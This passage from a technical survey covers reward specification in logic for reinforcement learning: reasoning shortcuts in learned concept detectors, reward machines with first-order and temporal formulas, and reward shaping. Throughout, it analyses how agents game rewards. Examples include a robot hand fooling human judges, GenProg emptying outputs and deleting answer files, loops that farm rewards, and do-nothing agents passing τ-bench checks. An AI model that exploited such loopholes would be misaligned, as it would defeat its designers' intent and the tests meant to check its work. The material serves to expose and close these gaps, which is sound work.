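
| Scene | Intended meaning | Concepts swapped | Concepts merged | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
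| Both | Both | Both | Red light | Stop |

The action is correct in every row, whichever meaning the network has learned. The network must read the empty scene as empty, but it can read each of the other three scenes in any of three ways, which gives 3³ = 27 consistent readings, 26 of them wrong. More images of the same four kinds of scene would not rule out any of the wrong ones.

The error matters once someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when someone is in the road. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for anything the network labels a pedestrian would not prevent this, because the network labels that person a red light.

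They describe such errors with a *concept remapping*, a function α that takes the true facts g of a scene to the facts that the network reports. Let β be the fixed logic that turns facts into an answer. A remapping is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one set of facts and yet

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ that occurs in training.}$$

The number of shortcuts in which the network always labels the same facts the same way equals the number of functions α that pass this test, minus one for the intended meaning. It depends on the logic β, the combinations of facts in the training data, the training objective, and the functions α that the network can learn.

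### Counting the readings of a digit sum

In a small arithmetic task, a network receives images of handwritten digits one at a time and assigns each shape a value from 0 to 9. It trains on two examples labelled only with their sums: a 4 and a 5 give 9, and a 3 and a 2 give 5. Ten ordered pairs of values add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four shapes fit the labels, and 59 of them are wrong. One wrong reading takes "4" to be 3, "5" to be 6, "3" to be 1 and "2" to be 4.

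| Added to training | What it changes | Readings left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 60 | |
| Redrawing each digit from its assigned value | Objective | 36 | A second network |
| Whether the first digit is larger | Logic | 15 | One more label per example |
| The product of the two digits | Logic | 4 | One more label per example |
| Both the comparison and the product | Logic | 1 | Two more labels per example |
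| The examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | Data | 1 | More varied examples |
| The true values of one "3" and one "5" | Objective | 1 | Labels for individual digits |

Redrawing helps because two shapes with the same value cannot both be redrawn correctly, but it leaves every reading that only shuffles the values. Adding the product still leaves four readings, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sums nor the products. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state that only the intended reading remains. This mistake is easy to make, which is a good reason to count the readings with a program.

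The number of wrong solutions that fit the labels also depends on which functions the network can learn. Suppose a network outputs two bits and is trained only on whether they differ. If it processes both bits together, 16 remappings fit the labels. If it must apply the same function to each bit separately, only two fit, the correct one and one that swaps 0 and 1. This restriction requires no extra labels, but the scene must divide cleanly into parts. Blocks on a table may qualify if another program has already separated them, although the network must see at least two blocks at once to judge a relation such as "on".

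The most obvious remedy is to label the concepts directly, and in the digit example two labels are enough. Other tasks can require far more, because a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations of concepts and misclassify the rest, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Labelling a few typical examples of each concept takes fewer labels, but it works only if images of the same concept form a distinct cluster inside the network. Designers can also add logical rules. For example, a rule that red and green lights are never on together would stop a network from classifying a pedestrian as a red light, provided the data include pedestrians at green lights. This remedy is not available in the digit example, because tightening the rules of addition would change the task.

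These remedies have a better record on simple problems than on realistic ones. Marconato and colleagues list ten, and nobody has tested most of them on most kinds of task. On the arithmetic and simple visual benchmarks they cover, concept labels removed every shortcut. On a benchmark of real driving images, researchers have tried four of the ten, including concept labels, and none removed every shortcut.

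Designers who have no concept labels can train several networks and compare the facts they predict. If the networks give the right answers but predict different facts, at least one of them has learned a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out shortcuts, because all of the networks may have learned the same one.

### The same ambiguity inside a reward

A neural reward machine uses a network to turn each image into probable facts, which move a reward machine between its states. Training adjusts the network until the machine's rewards match those in recorded episodes. Umili and colleagues built an early version in *Visual Reward Machines* (2023). Nobody has to write or label the predicates, but the rewards may not determine what the predicates mean.

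An office robot, for example, earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office after collecting coffee and mail in either order. A network that has swapped the labels "coffee" and "mail" still gives the correct reward in every possible episode. An engineer then reuses the network with a simpler reward machine for bringing coffee to the office. The robot brings the mail and receives the full reward. This specification gaming needs no clever strategy, because an ordinary learner will fetch whatever the network labels "coffee". If the original task had required coffee before mail, recorded episodes in which the robot collected them in the wrong order would have exposed the swap.

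A shortcut does no harm as long as the formula and the kinds of scene stay the same, because the reward is still correct. In reinforcement learning, it is hard to keep the kinds of scene the same, because an improving policy will produce new combinations of facts. The reward is guaranteed to be correct only for combinations that occurred in the network's training data. The sceptical view, that relational rewards move gaming into the definitions of predicates, is therefore stronger for trained networks than for hand-written code. An engineer could not detect the shortcut by inspecting the formula, because the word "coffee" would still be in the right place.

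### Errors that the agent looks for

The best-known case of an agent exploiting a learned judge dates from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI used a reward network, fitted to people's judgements of short video clips, to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The human judges had no good way to see depth, and the network learned from their mistakes. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

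That experiment used no written formula, but a predicate grasped(hand, object) trained on the same judgements would have had the same loophole. The error was also systematic. A hand moving at random would seldom have lined up with the camera and the object, so the judges might have seemed quite reliable in a test on random clips.

Li and colleagues describe a driving task with a similar weakness. A car must cross an intersection to collect a package and then return, without ever passing a red light. It can see only what is ahead of it, so it cannot see the light if it reverses through the intersection. If the light is green more often than red, thresholding turns "probably not red" into "not red", and the car has an incentive to reverse through without waiting. The fault lies in letting the agent choose a view in which the uncertainty works in its favour, since the detector's probability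 is as accurate as the available view allows. In their experiments, agents that used thresholding failed to learn this task.

### Vision-language models as detectors

Recent systems use a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, instead of training a new detector for each predicate. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a reward machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, identifies which facts hold in each image. The main experiments used reward machines written by experts, so that errors in the language model's machines would not affect the results.

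The detector's quality varied greatly between predicates. The table gives its results in a simulated scene with a robot arm, a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. Precision is the share of the detector's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds.

| Fact | Share of images where true | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
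| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Cube inside drawer | 17.0% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

These figures imply that the model called the drawer open in about a third of the images where it was closed. When it labeled the window open, it was right 42.8% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, since the window was open in 36.1% of all images. A simulator determines both states by reading a joint angle. The model did well when there was a clear visual cue, such as a handle that turns red when locked, and badly when it had to judge how far something had moved.

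Parac, Ardon and colleagues reduce the damage by basing the belief on both the labels and how often the model errs on each predicate, which they measure on a set of correctly labelled episodes. The belief also uses physical constraints, so wrongly labelling a drawer as open has no effect while the drawer is still locked. The next table gives the share of attempts in which the trained policy completed the task.

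| Task | Labels taken as correct | Simple belief | Belief with constraints | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The simple belief, which treats errors as independent, performed no better than accepting every label. The constraints accounted for most of the improvement. This supports stating rewards in logic, because the designer can write into a formula that a locked drawer cannot open. The constraints could not compensate for the detector's errors when the task was to close the drawer and the window, the two facts it judged least accurately.

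Breaking the task into separate facts also worked better than asking the model about the whole task. When the reward came from asking the model whether the robot had put the cube in the drawer as instructed, policies succeeded in 2% of attempts, compared with 87% for RM-VLM. The comparison favours RM-VLM somewhat, because it also rewards progress through the machine.

These results don't show how reliable the detector would be with an agent that searches for its mistakes. The robot-arm policies learned from a fixed set of recorded episodes, so they could learn from errors already in the recordings but could not try new positions to find more. Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained agents by live trial and error only in a simple grid world of coloured shapes. There they used a smaller network trained on the vision-language model's labels. Its accuracy rounded to 100%, so the agents had almost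 no errors to exploit.

They used the same grid world to compare their method with Ground-Compose-Reinforce, a 2025 method that learns its detector from episodes labelled by people and then treats the detector's output as correct. The two methods reached the same final success rates, so the vision-language model's labels could replace human ones on that task. For a detector as poor as the one for the window, someone would need to repeat the error measurements made on recorded episodes, this time using images from the trained policy and checking whether the window was open.

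## The formula: first-order reward machines and the gaps that quantifiers leave

A formula can have loopholes however good the labelling function is. To find them, a designer has to know exactly when the formula is true, which is less obvious for tasks that take many steps than for on(red, blue). Researchers write such tasks mainly as reward machines with first-order formulas on their edges, or in temporal logic with arithmetic inside its atoms.

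### Reward machines

The gold-mining robot's progress from "no gold" to "has gold" was a small reward machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the general definition. A designer picks a set P of symbols, one for each event that matters. A *simple reward machine* then has a finite set U of states, including a start state, a set F of terminal states that end the episode, and two functions:

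$$\delta_u: U\times 2^{P}\to U\cup F,\qquad \delta_r: U\times 2^{P}\to \mathbb{R}.$$

Here $2^P$ is the set of all combinations of symbols that could be true together. At each step, the labelling function supplies one such combination, σ. A machine in state u moves to $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ and gives the reward $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$.

In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine stays in its start state until the robot reaches the coffee, then moves to a second state. From there, an edge with the formula "office and not decoration" leads to a terminal state and a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration at any point ends the episode with no reward.

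The machine's state records whether the robot already has the coffee, so ordinary learning algorithms work if the policy observes that state along with the environment.

### First-order formulas on the edges

Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, replace the symbols with first-order formulas. Their environment is a grid with numbered, coloured checkpoints and a goal in one corner. The labelling function reports only what is in the agent's current cell. For the task "visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal", their first-order reward machine has four states and three edges:

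$$u_0 \xrightarrow{\;\forall X\,\text{yellow}(X)\;} u_1 \xrightarrow{\;\exists X\,\text{blue}(X)\;} u_2 \xrightarrow{\;\text{goal}\;} u_A$$

The last edge pays a reward of 1. In ordinary logic, ∀X yellow(X) would mean that everything is yellow. In FORM it means that the agent has visited every checkpoint known to be yellow since the machine entered its current state. To keep track of this, the machine has a *buffer* of past observations. At each step it does the following:

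1. It adds the latest observation to the buffer.
2. It tests the formula on each edge out of its current state against the buffer.
3. If a formula is true, it follows that edge and empties the buffer. Otherwise it stays where it is.

A ground atom is true only if it is in the latest observation, and a "there exists" is true only if the latest observation contains a witness, an entity that satisfies the formula. A "for all" is true if the buffer as a whole contains every instance. A negation is true whenever the formula inside it is not. Facts the agent has not observed count as false (the closed-world assumption).

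Suppose checkpoints 0 and 1 are yellow and checkpoints 4 and 5 are blue.

| Step | Observation | Buffer when tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue(4) | blue(4) | Stays in u₀ |
| 2 | yellow(1) | blue(4), yellow(1) | Stays in u₀ |
| 3 | yellow(0) | blue(4), yellow(1), yellow(0) | Moves to u₁, empties buffer |
| 4 | Nothing | Empty | Stays in u₁ |
| 5 | blue(5) | blue(5) | Moves to u₂, empties buffer |
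| 6 | goal | goal | Moves to the end, pays 1 |

The visit to checkpoint 4 comes too early to count, as the task requires.

A propositional machine has no buffer, so its states have to record which yellow checkpoints the agent has visited. That takes one state for every subset. With n yellow and m blue checkpoints, the machine needs $2^n+2$ states and $n2^{n-1}+m+1$ edges, not counting self-loops. The table assumes two blue checkpoints.

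| Yellow checkpoints | Propositional machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 states, 7 edges | 4 states, 3 edges |
| 3 | 10 states, 15 edges | 4 states, 3 edges |
| 6 | 66 states, 195 edges | 4 states, 3 edges |

Part of this saving comes from moving information out of the machine and into the policy's input. The agent still needs to know which yellow checkpoints are left, so Ardon and colleagues add a yes-or-no indicator for each one to that input. The main benefit is a machine that is easier for a person to read and for an algorithm to learn.

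Ardon and colleagues measured that second benefit. Their system uses inductive logic programming to learn the machine from recorded attempts. For the task of visiting two yellow checkpoints and then the goal, it took 1.0 seconds to find the right first-order machine, compared with 16.3 seconds for a propositional one. On a longer task with a blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones, checkpoint 7 and the goal, learning the first-order machine took 12.8 seconds, while the propositional learner did not finish within its one-hour limit. The times were almost the same on a task where both machines had the same number of states.

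They also tested transfer by moving the machine from grids with two yellow checkpoints to grids with four and six. The formula needed no change. Each state of the machine has its own policy, so they retrained only the policy for visiting yellow checkpoints and kept the one for walking to the goal. This was much faster than training from scratch. Retraining both old policies gave only a marginal speed-up with six checkpoints, and a single policy for the whole machine did not transfer at all.

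Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that this evidence comes only from small, discrete environments, and point out that FORM depends on a labelling function whose numerical ranges someone has to fix in advance. Their own machines need no labelling function because the edges themselves contain arithmetic conditions on the environment's variables.

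### Temporal logic with arithmetic inside

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, take a similar step starting from linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". F φ means that φ is true now or at some later step, G φ that it is true at every step from now on, and X φ that it is true at the next step. In the usual version, the atoms are bare symbols and an engineer writes code to evaluate each one. Olivieri and colleagues replace these symbols with first-order formulas over a *theory*, such as arithmetic on real numbers, that defines what "+" and "<" mean.

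Their example is a warehouse robot that must pick up a particular box and then deliver it. They write the picking-up condition as

$$A:\quad (x-x_o)^2+(y-y_o)^2<r^2\;\wedge\; i=\text{H123}\;\wedge\;\text{weight}<10.$$

The robot is at (x, y), the box is at $(x_o, y_o)$, and i is the box's ID. If the robot is at (3.1, 4), the box is at (3, 4) and r is 0.2, the distance condition is 0.01 < 0.04. If the box also has the ID H123 and a weight of 8, A is true. The complete task is F(A ∧ X F B), where B is a similar condition for the delivery point. An SMT solver, a general program for deciding formulas like these, evaluates A and B from the current values of the variables, so the engineer doesn't have to write separate code to measure the distance and look up the box in a database.

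The full logic also allows *lookahead*, the use of a variable's value at the next step, so a formula can state that the robot's next x is greater than its current x. With lookahead, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable, so Olivieri and colleagues leave it out. In the remaining fragment, each first-order part of a formula concerns a single time step. They replace each part with a letter, and standard software turns the resulting formula into a reward machine. During training, the solver checks which letters are true at each step, so it acts as the labelling function. The parts can still contain quantifiers if the theory remains decidable with them, as real arithmetic does.

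A designer still has to choose r, and sensors still have to supply x, y and the ID. The thresholds that were hidden in *iGibson 2.0*'s simulator code are now in the formula, where a reader can question them.

Olivieri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a parking lot and a two-jointed robot arm, with 20 training runs per method. Rewards for completing a long formula are rare, so they created extra training data by reusing each experience as if the reward machine had been in a different state, and by relabelling failed attempts as successes at whatever the agent did reach. In the hardest parking task, the car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park. Only both techniques together produced a successful policy. On the arm, no method had the highest success rate throughout. None of the task formulas contained a quantifier, so these results concern the arithmetic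 and the order of events.

Neither paper measured gaming. Ardon and colleagues reported returns, learning times and transfer, and Olivieri and colleagues reported success rates, returns and regret. Both would have counted an episode as a success even if the agent met the encoded goal in an unwanted way.

### When "for all" has nothing to check

The loopholes in a formula follow from the rules for when it is true, so a designer can find many of them by hand. This supports the view that relational rewards make loopholes easier to find, but not that they reduce the number of loopholes.

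The formula for "every door is closed" is

$$\forall x\,(\text{door}(x)\rightarrow\text{closed}(x)).$$

The formula is false only if some door isn't closed, so it is true when there are no doors. Logicians call this vacuous truth.

The best-known case of a program exploiting vacuous truth involves GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty software by repeatedly making random changes and favouring the variants that pass the most tests. Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, describes a trial at MIT Lincoln Laboratory on a faulty sorting program in the conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). The tests checked that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program always output an empty list, which is vacuously in sorted order. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) include the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*,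 a collection of first-hand accounts.

As a formula, the test is a "for all" over positions in the output:

$$\forall i\,\forall j\,\big(i<j\rightarrow \text{out}[i]\le \text{out}[j]\big).$$

An empty list has no elements, so no two are out of order. GenProg used evolution instead of reinforcement learning, but any method that searches for a high score could find the same repair.

A robot can empty the range of a "for all" in several ways. Suppose door 1 is closed and door 2 is open.

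| What the robot does | Recorded facts afterwards | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Closes door 2 | door(1), closed(1), door(2), closed(2) | True |
| Takes door 2 off its hinges | door(1), closed(1) | True |
| Parks a cart that hides door 2 from the camera | door(1), closed(1) | True |
| Hangs a sheet over door 2, which the detector labels a curtain | door(1), closed(1), curtain(2) | True |

Once the robot has removed the door, there is no open door, so the formula is true of both the world and the records. The cart and the sheet leave an open door in place and only keep it out of the records.

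The kind of detector error that helps the robot depends on the formula. For "every door is closed", the robot gains when the detector misses an open door. For "some door is closed", it gains when the detector labels a closed cupboard a door, but not when the detector misses a door. An engineer who tunes the detector to give few false alarms makes the second formula harder to game and may make the first one easier. A single accuracy figure for door(x) therefore doesn't show how safe it is to reuse the predicate in another formula.

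In FORM, a task can also become impossible when a "for all" has no objects to range over. If a grid has no yellow checkpoints, the written definition makes ∀X yellow(X) true from the first step. The logic program that Ardon and colleagues use for learning also requires the formula to have just become true. An edge with this formula can therefore be taken immediately if it leaves the start state, but the same edge later in the machine could never be taken, because the formula would already have been true.

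"If, then" conditions leave a similar gap when nothing triggers them. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured how often trained policies satisfied a condition this way. In one version of the grid game FrozenLake, the agent had to reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a "reset" square after any visit to an "activation" square. A route through both squares took eight moves, the same as a route that avoided the activation square. For each policy, Bacchiani calculated the share of successful runs that met the reset condition vacuously, meaning that they would still have satisfied the formula if resetting had been impossible.

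Fifty policies rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula had a vacuous share that was, on average, 23.7 percentage points higher than that of comparably successful policies. With a graded reward for progress, the share was 16.5 points lower. In a taxi game, every policy avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, even those whose reward ignored the formula.

Avoiding a trigger isn't necessarily gaming, since a taxi's owner may be glad that it never needs maintenance. But if the taxi never needs maintenance, a perfect success rate doesn't show whether it would go when it had to. Bacchiani's formulas were propositional and the environments were small, so the results don't show how often an agent would hide or remove objects to satisfy a quantifier.

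### The easiest witness

A "there exists" formula is true as soon as one object satisfies it, and the agent can pick whichever object takes the least effort. Suppose a designer wants a cup on the table for a guest and writes ∃x (cup(x) ∧ on(x, table)). A dirty cup is three steps away and a clean one is twelve steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching the dirty cup is worth 0.9³, or 0.73, and fetching the clean one is worth 0.9¹², or 0.28, so a well-trained robot brings the dirty cup. If a cup is already on the table, the formula is true before the robot moves.

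A formula with two separate "there exists" parts can also have two different witnesses. Consider "lift a box, and later have a box at the loading dock":

$$F\big(\exists b\,\text{lifted}(b)\;\wedge\; X\,F\,\exists b\,\text{at\_dock}(b)\big).$$

If box 1 is on the floor and box 2 is already at the dock, the robot can satisfy the formula by lifting box 1 and putting it straight down again, because box 2 satisfies the rest. The designer meant both parts of the formula to refer to the same box, but in the fragment that Olivieri and colleagues use, no quantifier can extend from one moment to another. The designer has to name the box, or write out the whole formula once for each box and join the copies with "or", which brings back the long formulas that quantifiers are supposed to avoid.

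FORM is even more restrictive, because each of its quantifiers applies to only one predicate. The formula ∃X red(X) ∧ ∃X open(X) is true when the agent observes a closed red door and an open blue one. Expressing "a red door is open" therefore requires a separate predicate, such as red_and_open(X), which the labelling function has to compute.

### Facts from different times, and facts nobody saw

FORM's buffer suits "visit all yellow checkpoints" because nothing can undo a visit, but a door can reopen after it has been closed. Suppose there are two doors that swing open unless someone latches them, the robot sees only the door in front of it, and an edge has the formula ∀X closed(X).

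| Step | Event | Observation | Buffer when tested | Doors actually closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot pushes door 1 shut | closed(1) | closed(1) | Door 1 |
| 2 | Door 1 swings open behind the robot | Nothing | closed(1) | None |
| 3 | Robot pushes door 2 shut | closed(2) | closed(1), closed(2) | Door 2 |

At step 3 the machine follows the edge, although door 1 is open. The two doors were never closed at the same time.

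A designer who notices this might write ¬∃X open(X), "no door is open", instead. The two formulas are equivalent in ordinary logic if every door is either open or closed, but not in FORM, because FORM tests "there exists" against the latest observation only. The new formula correctly concerns the present, but the closed-world assumption leaves another loophole, because the robot can satisfy the formula just by looking at a wall. At step 2 the robot sees no door, so open(1) and open(2) both count as false and the formula is true while both doors stand open.

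Li and colleagues' driving task had a similar loophole, because a light the car could not see counted as not red. With temporal logic modulo theories, the solver would test ∀x (door(x) → closed(x)) at a single moment, which avoids the buffer problem as long as the recorded variables cover every door at that moment.

Software tests often treat missing evidence the same way. Weimer warns against tests that pass when a forbidden string is absent from the output, because a program that prints nothing will pass. In another GenProg experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One variant deleted that file and printed nothing, so the comparison found no difference. Lehman and colleagues add that the other variants then got perfect scores too. Deleting the answers is closer to reward tampering than to specification gaming, but it worked because the test treated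 finding no difference as proof of a match.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

A formula doesn't penalize damage to anything it leaves out. In the coffee task, suppose the direct route to the office takes four steps and crosses a decoration, while the way round takes six. If the formula only mentions coffee and the office, the direct route is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and the detour 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The robot will therefore break the decoration, even though it gains nothing from the breakage itself. Toro Icarte and colleagues prevent this by including "and not decoration" in the formula, but the robot still loses no reward for spilling the coffee on the carpet or blocking the corridor.

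GenProg produced a case of this too. Weimer reports an early trial on a web server with a security flaw in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The server had five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, but none covered POST. GenProg fixed the flaw by removing POST altogether. With a sixth test, it produced a good repair.

Published formulas for robots have gaps of the same kind. In two of the parking tasks that Olivieri and colleagues set, the car must "correctly park" at a position (a, b) with a heading θ of zero. The formula counts it as parked if, at any one step after the checkpoints,

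$$|x-a|+0.2\,|y-b|+0.02\,|\sin\theta|+0.02\,|\cos\theta-1|<0.0144.$$

The heading has small weights, so a car in exactly the right position can be turned by up to about 33° and still pass. Speed is recorded but does not appear in the formula, so a car that drives through the space without stopping also passes. Olivieri and colleagues don't report whether any policy did this.

The warehouse formula has a subtler gap. An empty gripper satisfies "weight < 10" because the weight variable is 0 when the robot carries nothing. A is supposed to mean that the robot has picked up the box, but if the robot gets the ID by scanning a label, it can satisfy A by standing beside the box and scanning the label. Adding "weight > 0" would fix this.

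### Repairs and their limits

Designers usually fix vacuous truth by adding an *existence condition*, which requires at least one object to check. For a list, this excludes the empty output but little else. The table shows which outputs pass for the input [3, 1, 2] as a designer adds conditions from left to right.

| Output | Sorted | And not empty | And same length as input | And same elements as input |
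|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| [1] | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| [1, 1, 1] | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| [1, 2, 3] | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last condition works because it ties the output to the input, which the agent does not control. The condition "Every door is closed, and there is at least one door" is as weak as those in the second column, because a robot can satisfy it by removing every door but one and closing that one.

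Adding an existence condition to some "if, then" conditions would be harmful. For example, adding "there is a fire" to "if there is a fire, sound the alarm" removes the vacuous case but also rewards a robot for starting a fire. Bacchiani recommends adding tests or scenarios that force the trigger to occur. Simulated fires in training would let the robot practice sounding the alarm without making fire part of the goal.

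Another repair is to set the list of entities before the episode starts. If the list has doors 1 and 2, the formula becomes closed(1) ∧ closed(2). Hiding door 2 no longer helps the robot, because an unobserved closed(2) counts as false. The closed-world assumption now helps the designer, as it generally does when a formula requires positive evidence instead of the absence of a problem. However, a robot with a blocked view gets no reward for work it has done.

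A fixed list also loses some of the flexibility that made relational rewards attractive, since it doesn't cover a door that a builder adds later. Where failing to find objects would make the task easier, someone other than the agent should supply the list. FORM takes its objects from the agent's own observations, so "all yellow checkpoints" leaves out any that the agent has never come across. Even with a supplied list, the labelling function has to distinguish the doors, or the robot could present door 1 twice and have it counted as two doors.

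Designers try to prevent side effects by adding conditions on what must not change, such as "every block other than the red one stays where it is". But if a green block is on top of the blue one, the robot can't put the red block there without violating that condition. A looser version, "every other block is on the table at the end", lets the robot clear the green block away, but also lets it scatter the rest. Both versions take away the reward if a person moves a block, which gives the robot a reason to keep people away from the table. They also protect only what the predicates describe, so a scratch on the table changes no ground atom unless someone has defined scratched(x).

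An agent can also satisfy any condition on what must not change by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) documents this in τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer requests under a company's rules. The checker compares the final state of a database with the correct one and, on some tasks, looks for certain text in the replies. In some tasks, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that stops immediately also leaves it unchanged, and such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An existence condition on the database can't distinguish the two agents, because the correct outcome is no change. The formula would have to require something only a working agent does, such as looking up the ticket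 and telling the customer why there is no refund.

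## From truth values to reward numbers

A formula is true or false, but a learning agent maximises a discounted sum of numbers. The designer has to decide when and how often a true formula yields a reward, and how large that reward is. A careless choice can make the reward gameable even if the formula and the labelling function are correct.

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. This *sparse* reward is hard to learn from, so the Lego researchers added intermediate rewards. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) reports a similar comparison in a 12-by-12 grid where an agent must pick up a key, then open a door. With a reward only for opening the door, five training runs averaged 0.20 out of a possible 1, the average that one successful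 run and four complete failures would give. With a reward machine that made picking up the key a separate stage, the average was 0.98. The agent could also observe the machine's state, so the rewards alone may not explain the whole difference.

### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

Suppose a designer pays 1 each time on(a, b) becomes true. The robot can put block a on block b in one step and take it off in the next. If it stacks the blocks and leaves them, it earns 1. If it stacks and unstacks them forever, with a discount factor of 0.95, it earns

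$$1+0.95^2+0.95^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.9025}\approx 10.26.$$

Each of these rewards is correct, because a is on b each time. The fault is that there is no penalty for taking the block off. Heavier discounting reduces the gain from the loop but never eliminates it. Even with a discount factor of 0.5, cycling yields a return of 1.33.

A terminal state in the reward machine removes this exploit. The machine enters that state the first time on(a, b) is true and gives a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the reward after termination as zero, so further stacking adds no reward.

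Even with a terminal state, a robot can repeatedly collect rewards that come before the end. Suppose the task is to build the tower on(a, b) ∧ on(b, c), and the designer gives a reward of 1 whenever b arrives on c and another 1 for the finished tower, which ends the episode. Building the tower takes two steps and earns 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. Moving b on and off c forever earns 10.26, so the robot has a reason not to finish, since finishing would stop the rewards. The designer can fix this with an intermediate state that has no edge back to the start. The machine enters it when b first arrives on c, so the robot collects that reward only once.

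Gómez Ruiz and colleagues found a milder case while training an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. The cart had to visit region A on the left, then go to region B on the right and stay there. Their reward machine gave a reward of 2 per step once the cart had reached A and 10 per step while it was in B. In some of ten training runs, the cart stayed near A and collected a total of about 800, compared with about 3,000 for runs that completed the task. Staying near A, unlike the block loop, was not the best policy under the reward, and the agent had settled on it without learning that B gave more.

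They added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed left of centre for 300 consecutive steps, starting anywhere between steps 100 and 200. All ten runs then reached about 3,000. The patch still has a loophole, since a cart that crossed the centre line once, at step 300, and then returned to A would never trigger it, but none of the runs converged on this policy.

### Potential-based shaping

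Stopping loops does not remove every distortion. Suppose the robot can place b on c quickly, which always works but leaves b tilted, so that a can't go on top. It can also place b carefully, which works half the time and ends the attempt if it fails. Even with the one-way state, the quick placement earns 1 and the careful one earns 0.5 × 1.95 = 0.975. A well-trained robot will therefore choose the quick placement, after which the tower can't be finished.

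Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of progress reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s), such as the number of conjuncts (the parts of the formula joined by "and") that are true in it. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over T steps, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so everything cancels except the two ends:

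$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the agent returns to where it started, this equals $(\gamma^T-1)\Phi(s_0)$, which is zero or negative for any nonnegative potential. Standing still for T steps gives the same amount, so a closed loop gains nothing over staying put. In the stacking loop, putting a on b earns 0.95, and taking it off one step later earns −1, which is discounted to −0.95, so the total is zero.

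Over an endless episode, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. The total extra reward is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies does not change. If the episode can end early, the designer must set the potential of the end state to zero, because otherwise the agent gains or loses reward by choosing where to stop.

Counting conjuncts works even when the robot has to undo one of them. Suppose a is on b, b is on the table, and the goal is again on(a, b) ∧ on(b, c). The first conjunct is true at the start, but the robot must make it false before it can lift b.

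| Move | Conjuncts true afterwards | Goal reward | Shaping reward | Discounted total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a off b | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Put b on c | 1 | 0 | +0.95 | −0.0975 |
| Put a on b | 2 (episode ends, potential set to 0) | 1 | −1 | −0.0975 |

A robot that never moves loses 0.05 at every step, for a total of −1. Finishing is therefore better by 0.9025, the same margin as with the sparse reward alone. However, the shaping discourages the first move, so counting conjuncts may be a poor guide for a learner that has not yet seen the whole sequence. Ng and colleagues also give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

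They also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than this kind of shaping or a positive linear transformation may make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. This theorem concerns optimal policies and doesn't guarantee that a learner will find one. It also means that shaping preserves the loopholes in the original reward. If pressing the red block against the blue one was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterwards.

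### Degrees of truth

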